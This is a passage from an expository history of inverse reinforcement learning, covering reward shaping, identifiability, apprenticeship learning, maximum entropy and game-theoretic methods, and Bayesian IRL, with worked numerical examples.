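Ng and Russell already knew by 1999 that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. That year, with Daishi Harada, they published *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a paper about "shaping", the practice of giving a learner extra rewards to guide it towards a distant goal. The paper discusses a case in which shaping went wrong. A learner on a simulated bicycle got a bonus for moving towards its destination but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

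Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to know which bonuses are safe. Pick any function Φ (phi) that gives each state a number, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add to its reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that this never changes which policies are optimal. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. They also proved that a bonus without this form will change which policies are optimal in at least some environment.

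The bee in the earlier example can fly straight to the clover or go by way of a hedge to the orchard, with γ at 0.9. If the hedge has a potential of 3 and everywhere else has 0, the reward for flying to the hedge rises by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The reward for flying on from the hedge falls by 3, which is 2.7 after discounting, so the two changes cancel. The orchard route is still worth 4.05 and the clover 3.6, so the bee behaves as before, although someone reading the new reward function might think it likes reaching hedges and dislikes leaving them.

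The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the same behaviour is optimal under the shaped reward and the original in any environment, including one with a net over the orchard. We therefore can't distinguish the two rewards by changing the landscape, but we don't need to distinguish them to predict the bee. The ambiguity about clover is different because whether clover is worth −1 or 0.5 can change what the bee should do, and an experiment can reveal which value is right.

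Shaping can change behaviour if the discount factor changes, because the bonus cancels only for the γ in its formula. For an impatient bee with γ at 0.7, the hedge route still gives the bonus of 2.7 first, but the later cost of 3 counts for only 2.1, so the route gains 0.6. This raises the orchard's value from 2.45 to 3.05, while the clover is worth 2.8. The bee should therefore choose the clover under the original reward but the orchard under the shaped one.

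Cao and colleagues generalised this. They considered Boltzmann-rational agents, whose choice frequencies show how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. An observer who sees such an agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. In practice, it may be harder to find two bees that differ only in how much they discount future rewards.

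### When ambiguity is harmless

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. They note that it is often unnecessary to identify the reward uniquely, because every reward that fits the data may lead to the same outcome in the intended application.

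Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a source of data as a function *f*. If the true reward is R, then f(R) is what the observer would see with unlimited data. Two rewards belong to the same group if *f* gives the same result for both, and no algorithm that relies on that data can tell them apart. The paper defines the ambiguity of a data source as this division of all possible rewards into groups.

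The definition lets us check whether a source of data is good enough for a given purpose. The biologist's data put every reward that ranks the orchard above the clover into one group. That is enough to predict what the bee will do while both patches are open, because every reward in the group implies the same behaviour. Once the net is up, some of these rewards imply that the bee will go to the clover and others that it will stay at home, so the biologist needs different data.

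### Learning from more than one task

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent could get such data from a person. The person has the same unknown reward, θ, across a series of tasks, and each task adds its own known reward. In their example, θ covers the principles of good driving, such as courtesy to other road users, and the task might be parallel parking. A car rewarded only for parking might park perfectly but block in the cars around it.

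One task is never enough to identify θ. But two values of θ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant, which Amin and colleagues regard as merely a difference in representation. Even the scale of the reward, which made no difference to Kalman's controller, can now be found by comparison with the known task rewards.

If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the person's reward function θ quickly. Suppose every state's reward is between −1 and 1, and one reference state has a reward of 0. In each task, the person can either stay in a state or move to the reference state, and the agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays, θ plus the bonus must be at least 0 in that state, and if the person leaves, the sum must be at most 0. The agent then sets the next bonus so that the person's choice will halve the remaining range.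 After eight demonstrations, the range is less than 0.01 wide. Each demonstration covers every state, so more states don't require more demonstrations.

It is hard to imagine doing this with a driver. To learn how much she minds boxing in a neighbour, the agent would have to keep raising the payment until she did it. Amin and colleagues therefore also considered tasks that the agent does not choose. The agent tracks the region of θ values that are still possible and proposes the policy that would be best if the centre of the region were the true value. The person responds only if the policy is not good enough, by demonstrating a better one. The agent then removes the half of the region that the demonstration rules out.

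The agent may never identify θ this way, since the same task could come up every day, but then it doesn't need to, because it can repeat what the person showed it the first time. Amin and colleagues prove that the total number of mistakes grows no faster than about the square of the number of unknown weights. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.1, their proof gives a limit of a little over 1,000 mistakes. That limit is for the worst case, where tasks are chosen to make the agent fail, but they also show that no algorithm can guarantee that mistakes grow more slowly than the number of weights. The method also asks a lot of the person, who has to recognise every bad policy and demonstrate an optimal one.

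### Was this already objective uncertainty?

Ng and Russell arguably had the idea of objective uncertainty in 2000, without naming it. The Sambuz slides quote them as saying that an agent's designer may have only "a very rough idea" of which reward would produce desirable behaviour. A robot built by such a designer should serve a reward that nobody has written down, and their paper proves that demonstrations will not determine which reward that is. Designing a robot to allow for the possibility that its reward is wrong is a small step from there.

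But in the paper, only the designer is uncertain, and only until the heuristics have picked a reward for the robot to optimise. Settling on one reward is reasonable if the robot works in the same environment as its teacher, because every reward in the fitting set makes the teacher's policy optimal. Learning more about the reward would then give the robot no reason to abandon that policy, so this case doesn't meet the earlier definition of objective uncertainty, which requires that learning more could change what the machine ought to do.

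The netted orchard is different. Suppose a beekeeper's robot can carry the hive to the clover or leave it in the shed, and must do what is best by the bees' own reward. The shed is worth 0 to them. The clover is worth either −1 or 0.5, and the robot considers these equally likely. Moving the hive is worth −0.25 on average, so if the robot has to decide now, it should leave the hive in the shed. If it could first release one bee and see where it goes, it would move the hive only when the clover was worth 0.5, for an average of 0.25. The robot should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.25 to watch that bee. A robot that accepted the linear programme's answer of −1 would expect to gain nothing by watching.

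This calculation requires a robot that keeps track of both possibilities while it acts, and a probability for each. The 2000 paper provides neither. Its optimality condition only separates the rewards that fit the behaviour from those that do not. A robot could do without probabilities by preparing for the worst case, but it would still have to keep track of all the rewards that fit.

Ng and Russell left for later the questions of how to deal with noisy data and suboptimal agents, how to extend their approach to partially observable environments, and how to design experiments that make the reward easier to identify. None of these questions is about how a machine should act while it is still unsure which reward to serve.

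Amin and colleagues describe a machine that acts for a person whose reward it does not know, though even their machine behaves as if its central guess were true and never asks the person. Their paper extends an unpublished one that Amin and Singh wrote in early 2016, in which a learner chooses environments but only observes how another agent behaves in them. The version in which the machine acts for the person came in 2017, after the assistance game had been published, and Amin and colleagues cited articles on AI safety among their reasons for doing the work.

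## Apprenticeship learning: performing well without knowing the reward

In 2004 Ng and Pieter Abbeel, his student at Stanford, published a method for getting a machine to perform a task as well as its teacher. They treated the reward function as a means to that end rather than as the goal. Their main example was driving. Both could drive, but neither was confident he could write down a reward function for it. Engineers usually adjusted a robot's reward by hand until the robot did what they wanted. Abbeel and Ng believed that the difficulty of specifying a reward was a significant barrier to the wider use of reinforcement learning.

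Most earlier systems that learned from a teacher used no reward and copied the teacher's action in each situation. One exception had a robot arm follow the teacher's movement, with a penalty for straying from it. A car can't follow a recorded path, because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng therefore wanted to learn the trade-offs the driver was making, which should carry over from one stretch of traffic to the next.

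### Matching what the expert accumulates

They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as Ng and Russell had done for large environments:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and w lists the unknown weights. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Abbeel and Ng call μ(π) the policy's feature expectations, meaning the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, even if they choose different actions.

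Suppose there are two features, keeping a safe distance and driving at the speed limit. Multiplying each feature's total by 1 − γ gives the share of driving time when it is present, with later moments counting for less. An expert with feature expectations of (0.70, 0.30) keeps a safe distance 70 per cent of the time and drives at the limit 30 per cent of the time. The learner estimates these numbers from recordings of the expert's driving.

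It then repeats three steps, much as Ng and Russell's third algorithm does. It finds the weights for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, finds the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list. Abbeel and Ng limited the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) to at most 1. The loop stops once the margin is no more than a chosen tolerance ε.

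Finding the weights is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classification method, uses to separate two groups of points. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, in which the weights point from the closest match found so far towards the expert.

Suppose the learner starts with a poor policy at (0.58, 0.11). The expert is ahead by 0.12 on distance and 0.19 on speed, so the simpler version rewards both in those proportions. Suppose the best policy for these weights reaches (0.78, 0.51), which is better than the expert on both features but does not match it. To get closer, the learner can mix its two policies by flipping a coin at the start of each trip to choose which one to follow for the whole trip. A fair coin gives averages of (0.68, 0.31), the closest any mixture of these two policies can get to the expert.

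### Why the true weights do not matter

Let μ_E be the expert's feature expectations and μ_L the learner's, and suppose that the distance between them is at most ε. For any weights w with a norm of at most 1,

|w·μ_E − w·μ_L| = |w·(μ_E − μ_L)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ_E − μ_L‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If two lists of numbers are multiplied item by item and the results are added, the total is at most the product of the lists' norms. The left side is the difference in value between the expert and the learner, so the learner's value is within ε of the expert's.

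In the example, the difference between the expert and the learner is (0.02, −0.01), which has a norm of √0.0005, or about 0.022. The learner does worse than the expert by 0.02 if only safe distance matters, and better by 0.01 if only speed matters. Its largest possible loss is about 0.022, which occurs when the driver likes distance and dislikes speed, with weights of about (0.89, −0.45). The expert's true weights are within the range that the proof covers, so the learner doesn't need to identify them.

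Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. With 15 features, an error of 0.1 in the average reward per step and 95 per cent confidence, the guarantee still requires about 19,000 demonstrations, although they used one in their driving experiment.

The proof also assumes that the list of features is complete. If the expert cares about something that isn't on the list, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the maximum size of the missing part of the reward. A learner without a feature for pedestrians could match a driver's lanes and speeds perfectly, and the proof would not guarantee that it avoids pedestrians.

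### Grids and driving styles

Abbeel and Ng first tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, about a tenth of which carried a reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The learner came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. A method that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and otherwise moved at random, needed far more demonstrations. Two other methods learned a single rule of movement for each region, which was too coarse, and they never matched the expert's performance.

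In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at a fixed 56 miles an hour, faster than the rest of the traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car ahead or behind. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, Abbeel and Ng looked at the resulting policies and picked one.

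In the "nice" style, the demonstrator had no collisions and spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane. The learner spent 60.4 per cent of the time there and hit almost nothing. In the "nasty" style, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time. The learner was in collision 13.3 per cent of the time, but spent much less time in the middle lane than the demonstrator. Nobody had specified a true reward for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could not use one to score the learner. They reported that it reproduced the general character of every style.

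The weights also made sense. In two of the styles, the demonstrator was in collision 6 per cent of the time. One driver stayed mostly off the road on the right and came back to ram cars, while the other stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone. The first policy's reward gave collisions a weight of 0.108, the highest of any reported feature. The second gave them only 0.009, compared with 0.813 for being in the middle lane. The algorithm had apparently distinguished a driver who meant to hit cars from one who didn't care, although Abbeel and Ng point out that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

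### What the guarantee made unnecessary

Ng and Russell needed heuristics to choose among the many rewards that fit the expert's behavior. Abbeel and Ng did not have to choose, because their learner performs about as well as the expert under all of them. Neither a probability distribution over the reward weights nor a question to the expert would improve that guarantee.

How much it helps to know the true reward weights depends on the standard set for the learner. If the learner only has to do as well as the expert, knowing them adds almost nothing, but if it has to do as well as possible for the person it drives, knowing them can help a great deal. A passenger who cares only about speed would rather have the policy at (0.78, 0.51) on every trip than on half of them. Apprenticeship learning doesn't need to represent uncertainty about the reward because it aims only to match the expert's performance,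 which it can do without resolving that uncertainty.

It also changed what the inferred "reward" was. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which compares the algorithm with a proposal for AI alignment, describes the weights in each round as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from every policy found so far. The learner then searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert. On this reading, the weights describe how the learner still differs from the expert rather than offering a hypothesis about what the expert wants.

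The guarantee holds only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstration, since the learner has no record of what the expert would accumulate elsewhere, but researchers still used the weights in new places. Ge's lecture slides *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a later experiment in which a car learned weights from demonstrations in one car park and planned its route through another. They also describe a four-legged robot that learned from about 20 labelled footsteps on an easy board and then had to cross harder ground. In both cases, reward ambiguity could matter again, as it did when the net went over the orchard. The researchers dealt with this by testing whether the robot worked.

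The method also assumes that the demonstrator acts as if no one were learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later proved that such a demonstration can be a poor way to teach.

### Helicopters

The best-known results of apprenticeship learning came from Stanford's model helicopters. Even a simple helicopter manoeuvre involves many trade-offs. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) used a reward with 24 features, including errors in position and speed, the size of each control input and how quickly the inputs changed. They recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weight of each feature.

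The weights it produced along the way were often unsafe to fly. Each round's weights only have to expose a difference from the expert, and the guarantee applies to the policies the algorithm has collected by the end. A bad intermediate policy does no harm in a simulator, but it can crash a real helicopter. The team therefore chose the weights by hand, using the algorithm as a guide and raising or lowering the weights for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the forward flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it had not done when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for rapid changes in the controls.

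This was enough for the helicopter to fly four manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had completed before. One was the tail-in funnel, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle, pitched steeply, with its tail towards the centre. It flew twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres and a heading error of 15 degrees, whereas expert pilots can fly one or two circuits at most. The helicopter therefore outdid people using reward weights that came partly from inverse reinforcement learning on a person's flying and partly from engineers' judgement.

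Four years later the team had largely stopped trying to infer weights. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept roughly the best five. They treated these as imperfect attempts at the same intended path, each flown at a slightly different pace, and used them all to estimate that path. The reward penalised the helicopter for leaving the estimated path. A fairly wide range of such rewards worked well, probably because a helicopter could nearly fly that path.

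With this approach the helicopters learned new manoeuvres in under an hour and flew whole airshows, often better than the pilot who taught them. They performed "chaos", which many consider the hardest manoeuvre, after the pilot had demonstrated only flips on the spot. The unknown was now the pilot's intended path, and the exact reward hardly mattered. Abbeel and Ng had rejected path-following for cars in 2004, but an aerobatic helicopter has no traffic to avoid.

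### Copying routes and predicting them

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, went further and did not assume that the expert had a reward at all. They worked on outdoor robots that turn a map into a grid of costs and plan the cheapest route across it. Designers can usually see which route a robot should take, but setting costs that produce it means adjusting many numbers at once. Ratliff and his colleagues learned the costs from examples. For each example, they looked for weights that satisfy

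w·f(expert's route) ≥ w·f(other route) + L(other route)

for every other route. Here f adds up the features along a route, and L measures how far the route departs from the expert's, for instance by counting the places it visits that the expert avoided. A nearly identical route may score almost as well as the expert's, but a very different one has to score much worse. If no weights satisfy every condition, the method allows violations at a price. The same weights have to work for all the example maps, because the aim is to plan routes on new ones.

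In one experiment, a single example route on a satellite image taught the planner to stay on roads, and a different example taught it to hide among the trees. The team also trained a classifier to predict the expert's next step directly. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor. Even at 85 per cent accuracy, it has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting 20 steps in a row right if its errors are independent.

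Ratliff and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about whether a real reward explains the behaviour. A robot built this way has nothing to be uncertain about, because its cost function only has to produce the right routes, not match a true reward. By then, Russell's problem had become useful to people with quite different interests from his. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) cites his 1998 abstract as a source for imitation learning.

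Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum margin planning works poorly with imperfect demonstrators, because there may be no weights that make their behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. They also found feature matching ambiguous, because many mixtures of policies can produce the expert's averages and Abbeel and Ng had no principle for choosing among them. In the earlier driving example, the coin toss makes the driver mediocre on some trips and excellent on others, although the expert may drive the same way every day.

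Their solution was to choose the probability distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. If P(ζ) is the probability of a path ζ and f(ζ) lists its feature totals, the problem is to maximise the entropy

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) being equal to the expert's average. When actions have predictable results, the solution has the form

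P(ζ) ∝ exp(w·f(ζ))

Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. The best weights are those that make the demonstrated paths most probable. With these weights, the learner's features match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies whatever the expert's real weights are.

The maximum entropy formula resembles the one Rust used for Zurcher's bus engines, but it applies to whole paths instead of single actions. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and one branches off at the first junction while the other two separate later. A model that divides probability equally at each junction gives the first route a half and the others a quarter each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

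Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded 25 drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the road network as over 300,000 segments. The 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After removing unsuitable trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

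| Model | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probabilities at each junction, using learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvements over the other models were statistically significant, though the last one was small. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts most of the distance. The learned weights also included a penalty equivalent to 1.4 seconds for each new road segment, which discouraged routes of many short roads.

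The model can also infer where a driver is going. It calculates how probable the route so far would be for each possible destination, then combines this with a prior using Bayes' rule. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion study from 2008, also predicts the driver's next turn. Ziebart and his colleagues suggested warning drivers about traffic ahead, and saw an advantage in never having to ask them about their route or destination.

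The maximum entropy method produces a single set of weights, whether it has data from two drivers or two thousand. Its probabilities describe which paths a driver with those weights might take, not how uncertain the observer should be about the weights.

### Playing against the worst possible reward

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that, under Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, a learner that matches the expert can do only slightly better or worse than the expert. The policy at (0.78, 0.51) beats the expert on both safe distance and speed, but the matching algorithm mixes it with a worse policy to bring the averages down to the expert's. A designer who inspected the policies might keep the better one, but the algorithm does not favor it.

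Syed and Schapire assumed that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters. They then set up a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert:

max over policies π of min over weights w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. With the policy at (0.78, 0.51), the learner is ahead by 0.08 on distance and 0.21 on speed, so it gains at least 0.08 whatever weights the opponent chooses. With the mixture at (0.68, 0.31), the opponent can put all the weight on distance and leave the learner 0.02 behind.

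The learner can always do at least as well as the expert. If the opponent had to choose the weights first, the learner could respond with the best policy for those weights, which cannot be worse than the expert's. John von Neumann proved that the order of play does not affect the result of such a game, so the learner has the same guarantee when it chooses first. Syed and Schapire solved the game with an algorithm that repeatedly shifts weight towards the features on which the learner is doing badly and finds the best policy for the new weights.

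The experiments used a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, causing 1.1 collisions per second. The matching algorithm also caused 1.1, while the new algorithm drove just as fast but caused 0.5. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash, causing 2.23 collisions per second. The matching algorithm reproduced this behavior exactly, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions. It did the same when it had no expert to learn from.

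Much of this improvement came from telling the learner which features were good. If the designer is unsure, Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative. The opponent can then penalize any departure from the expert, for example by choosing a reward that disfavors speed if the learner drives faster than the expert, or one that favors speed if it drives slower. When the learner does not know whether any feature is good or bad, its best worst-case strategy is therefore to match the expert's features.

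This resembles a machine responding cautiously to an unknown objective, nine years before the assistance game. The weights are part of what the car has to maximise, they are still unknown when it chooses its policy, and learning them could change what it ought to do. This fits the earlier definition of objective uncertainty except for the average, because the car ranks policies by their worst case.

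But the car cannot learn the weights. It observes the expert before the game begins, and nothing it sees on the road afterwards is evidence about them. By von Neumann's theorem, its cautious policy is also optimal for one particular set of weights, the opponent's best choice. A car given those weights as its known reward could drive in exactly the same way. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that will get no more evidence can act on a single average reward. In both cases, uncertainty affects which reward the designers should give the machine, but the machine doesn't need to represent that uncertainty when it acts.

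Worst-case reasoning could be combined with asking questions, though Syed and Schapire did not do this. In the earlier kitchen example, a robot that prepares for the worst case should ask, because asking guarantees 9 and making coffee guarantees nothing. Even if its user has ordered coffee on each of the last thousand mornings, it should still ask as long as the user might want tea. To know when to stop asking, the robot needs some idea of how likely the user is to want tea.

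## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: a probability distribution over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir argued that behaviour usually provides too little information to identify a single reward function, and that the observer should instead assign a probability to each possible one.

Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states. The agent keeps trying to return to state 1, where its usual action leaves it in place with a probability of 0.4 and takes it to state 2 or state 3 with a probability of 0.3 each. The reward may be in state 1 itself, or the agent may go there for the chance of reaching state 2 or state 3. Similarly, someone who visits the same café every day may like the café, or she may hope to run into one of two friends who sometimes drop in. Ramachandran and Amir wanted to keep all three explanations and know how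 probable each one was.

They had two uses in mind. One was to learn the reward for its own sake, as in models of how animals and people learn, or in economists' work on eliciting preferences. They also suggested that a poker program could do better against a weak human player by learning how the player values money and which hands the player likes. The other use was apprenticeship learning. The same posterior works for both, even though the poker program would use the player's reward against the player and the apprentice is supposed to serve the expert's reward. None of the paper's 14 references is about the dangers of AI.

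Other researchers had put probabilities on what someone wants before Ramachandran and Amir did. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* describes how Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Russell's former student Ronald Parr assumed a probability distribution over a person's utility functions and refined it to decide which questions were worth asking. A year after Ng and Russell's algorithms appeared, Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001) used observed behaviour instead of questions in *Learning an Agent’s Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, though they worked with decision trees rather than MDPs. Ramachandran and Amir cite neither work. They were, however, the first to apply Bayesian inference to reward functions in an MDP, and later researchers credit them with that.

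### From prior to posterior

Besides a prior over reward functions, P(R), the observer needs a behaviour model. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert is more likely to take an action the higher its long-run value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(αQ*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(αQ*(s, b, R))

This is Boltzmann rationality, the formula that Rust used for Zurcher's bus engines, where Q* is now the long-run value under the candidate reward R. The sum runs over the actions *b* available in state *s*. α represents the observer's confidence in the expert. When α is zero, the expert chooses at random, and as α grows, the expert's choices approach optimality.

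Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the expert is not experimenting and does not change policy over time. Each choice is then a separate piece of evidence, and the posterior is

P(R | observations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Suppose the biologist is considering two rewards for her bee. Under the nectar reward, flying to the orchard is worth 2 more than flying to the clover. Under the home reward, the clover is worth 2 more. With α at 1, a nectar-seeking bee chooses the orchard with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a home-loving bee does so with probability 0.12. If the biologist starts from even odds, one flight to the orchard raises the probability of the nectar reward to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. If the second flight is to the clover instead, the probability returns to 0.5. If she had assumed a perfectly optimal bee, those two different choices would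 have ruled out both rewards.

How quickly she becomes confident depends on α. The first flight raises her confidence to only 0.73 when α is 0.5, but to 0.998 when α is 3. Ramachandran and Amir treated α as known, although an observer would usually have to guess it.

The 2007 paper mistakenly absorbs the formula's denominator, a sum over actions that depends on R, into a constant. Without that sum, adding 1 to every state's reward would make the reward function look far more probable, even though the expert's behaviour would not change. With γ at 0.9 and α at 1, the addition would raise every Q* by 10 and multiply the reward function's weight by about 22,000 for each observed choice. More recent work, such as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), divides by the sum over actions, so the added 10 cancels.

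The prior lets the observer use what she already knows. If she knows nothing, she can treat all rewards within some limit as equally probable. If she expects most states to be of no interest, she can choose a prior concentrated near zero. For a task with a goal, she can choose one that makes most rewards low and a few high. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, when the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known, the algorithm of 2000 amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior concentrated near zero. They preferred to use the whole posterior, because it often has several peaks and the highest may not represent the rest.

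### Walking through the possible rewards

With even a few dozen states, there are far too many reward functions for anyone to calculate the posterior of each. Ramachandran and Amir instead drew samples from it with a method called PolicyWalk. It treats the possible reward functions as points on a grid and takes a random walk across them:

1. Start from a random reward function and find its optimal policy.
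2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, which differs slightly from the current one.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal for the new reward. If it is not, update the policy, which usually takes only a few steps of calculation.
4. If the new reward is more probable than the current one, move to it. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
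5. Go back to step 2.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. After one orchard flight, for example, the home reward is 0.135 times as probable as the nectar reward. A walk between just those two would accept every proposed move to the nectar reward and 13.5 per cent of proposed moves away from it, so it would spend 88 per cent of its time at the nectar reward. The method uses only ratios, so it doesn't require calculating the total over all possible rewards.

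Ramachandran and Amir proved that with a uniform prior the number of steps needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. This affects the likelihood, although they thought it harmless because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If α stays the same, rewards a tenth of the size describe an expert who makes many more mistakes, so each observation is weaker evidence. The guarantee therefore applies mainly to posteriors that the data have not shifted very far from the prior.

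### Random worlds and dungeons

Ramachandran and Amir compared their method with Ng and Russell's on random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned by trial and error, and they stopped it slightly before it reached the optimal policy. The other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, the Bayesian method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true reward, and the policies it produced lost less value.

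The result for policies is more meaningful than the one for rewards, which used the ordinary distance between two lists of rewards. That distance grows if someone adds 10 to every state's reward in one list, even though behaviour stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* criticises other work for using this measure, because rewards that are close by it can have very different consequences, and rewards that are far apart can have similar ones. The comparison also favoured the newer method, because Ng and Russell had designed theirs for optimal experts.

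A world of 16 states was small enough for Ramachandran and Amir to check the posterior directly. They collected the randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to behave in the same way and plotted them beside samples from PolicyWalk. The two sets of points looked very similar.

Ramachandran and Amir also tested the value of a good prior on adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. A state records where the agent is and facts such as whether it has a key. Many of these facts don't affect the reward at a given moment. For example, when the agent is picking up the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door somewhere is locked. They therefore used a prior based on the Ising model, a formula from the physics of magnets, under which states that differ in one fact are likely to have related rewards. The rewards inferred with this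 prior were significantly closer to the true ones than those inferred with two general-purpose priors.

### Why the average reward is enough

A learner with a posterior still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir measured the loss from a policy π, if the true reward is R, by how much worse it does than the best policy for R:

loss(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

They asked which policy has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. The learner might seem to need to compare every policy against every possible reward, but there is a short cut. The value of a policy from a starting state *s* is

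V^π(s, R) = w(s, π) · R

where R lists the reward of each state and w(s, π) lists how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The visits depend on the policy and the environment, and the reward affects neither. Value is therefore linear in the reward, and the average value over the posterior is

E[V^π(s, R)] = w(s, π) · E[R]

The right-hand side is the value the policy would have if the mean reward were the true one. The other part of the loss, V*(R), does not depend on the policy the learner chooses. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the smallest expected loss.

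For the bee at the hive, with γ = 0.9, suppose the orchard is worth either 5 or 3 with equal probability and the clover is worth 4. The orchard route is then worth either 4.05 or 2.43, an average of 3.24. If the orchard were known to be worth 4, the route would also be worth 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The clover route is worth 3.6, so a machine choosing for the bee should pick the clover whether the orchard's value is uncertain or known to be 4.

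Ramachandran and Amir claim slightly too much for the theorem. They state it for a whole family of ways to combine losses from different starting states, but the proof works only for adding them up. Imagine a robot that must send each of two hives to clover or to heather and thinks it equally likely that the bees prefer either. The losses from a wrong choice are:

| | First hive | Second hive |
| --- | --- | --- |
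| Sent to heather, bees prefer clover | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sent to clover, bees prefer heather | 1 | 1.1 |

The best policy for the mean reward sends the first hive to clover and the second to heather, and loses 1 in total whichever the bees prefer. Sending both to clover loses either 0 or 2.1 in total, which is slightly worse on average. But if only the larger of the two hives' losses counts, splitting the hives still loses 1, while sending both to clover loses 0.55 on average.

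When losses are added up, the theorem implies that a machine unsure of its objective can act exactly like one that is certain. The kitchen robot gives coffee a probability of 0.6 and tea 0.4. If it cannot ask, it can make coffee, for an expected value of 6, make tea, for 4, or bring a tray with hot water and both sachets, which is worth 7 to either kind of user. It should hedge by bringing the tray. But a robot certain that its user valued coffee at 6, tea at 4 and the tray at 7 would do the same. An observer could not tell the two robots apart by watching them, and could use IRL to attribute the same average reward to either one.

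An agent that plans with the full distribution over rewards and one that plans with only the mean would act differently only if they could still learn more about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's apprentice can't, because it receives all its observations before it computes the mean reward and hands it to an ordinary planning algorithm. The apprentice ranks its policies by expected reward under a belief about someone else's objective, and Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 that it could discard everything about that belief except the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reused the theorem in 2016 for a robot that has stopped learning about its user.

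### Doubts about the average

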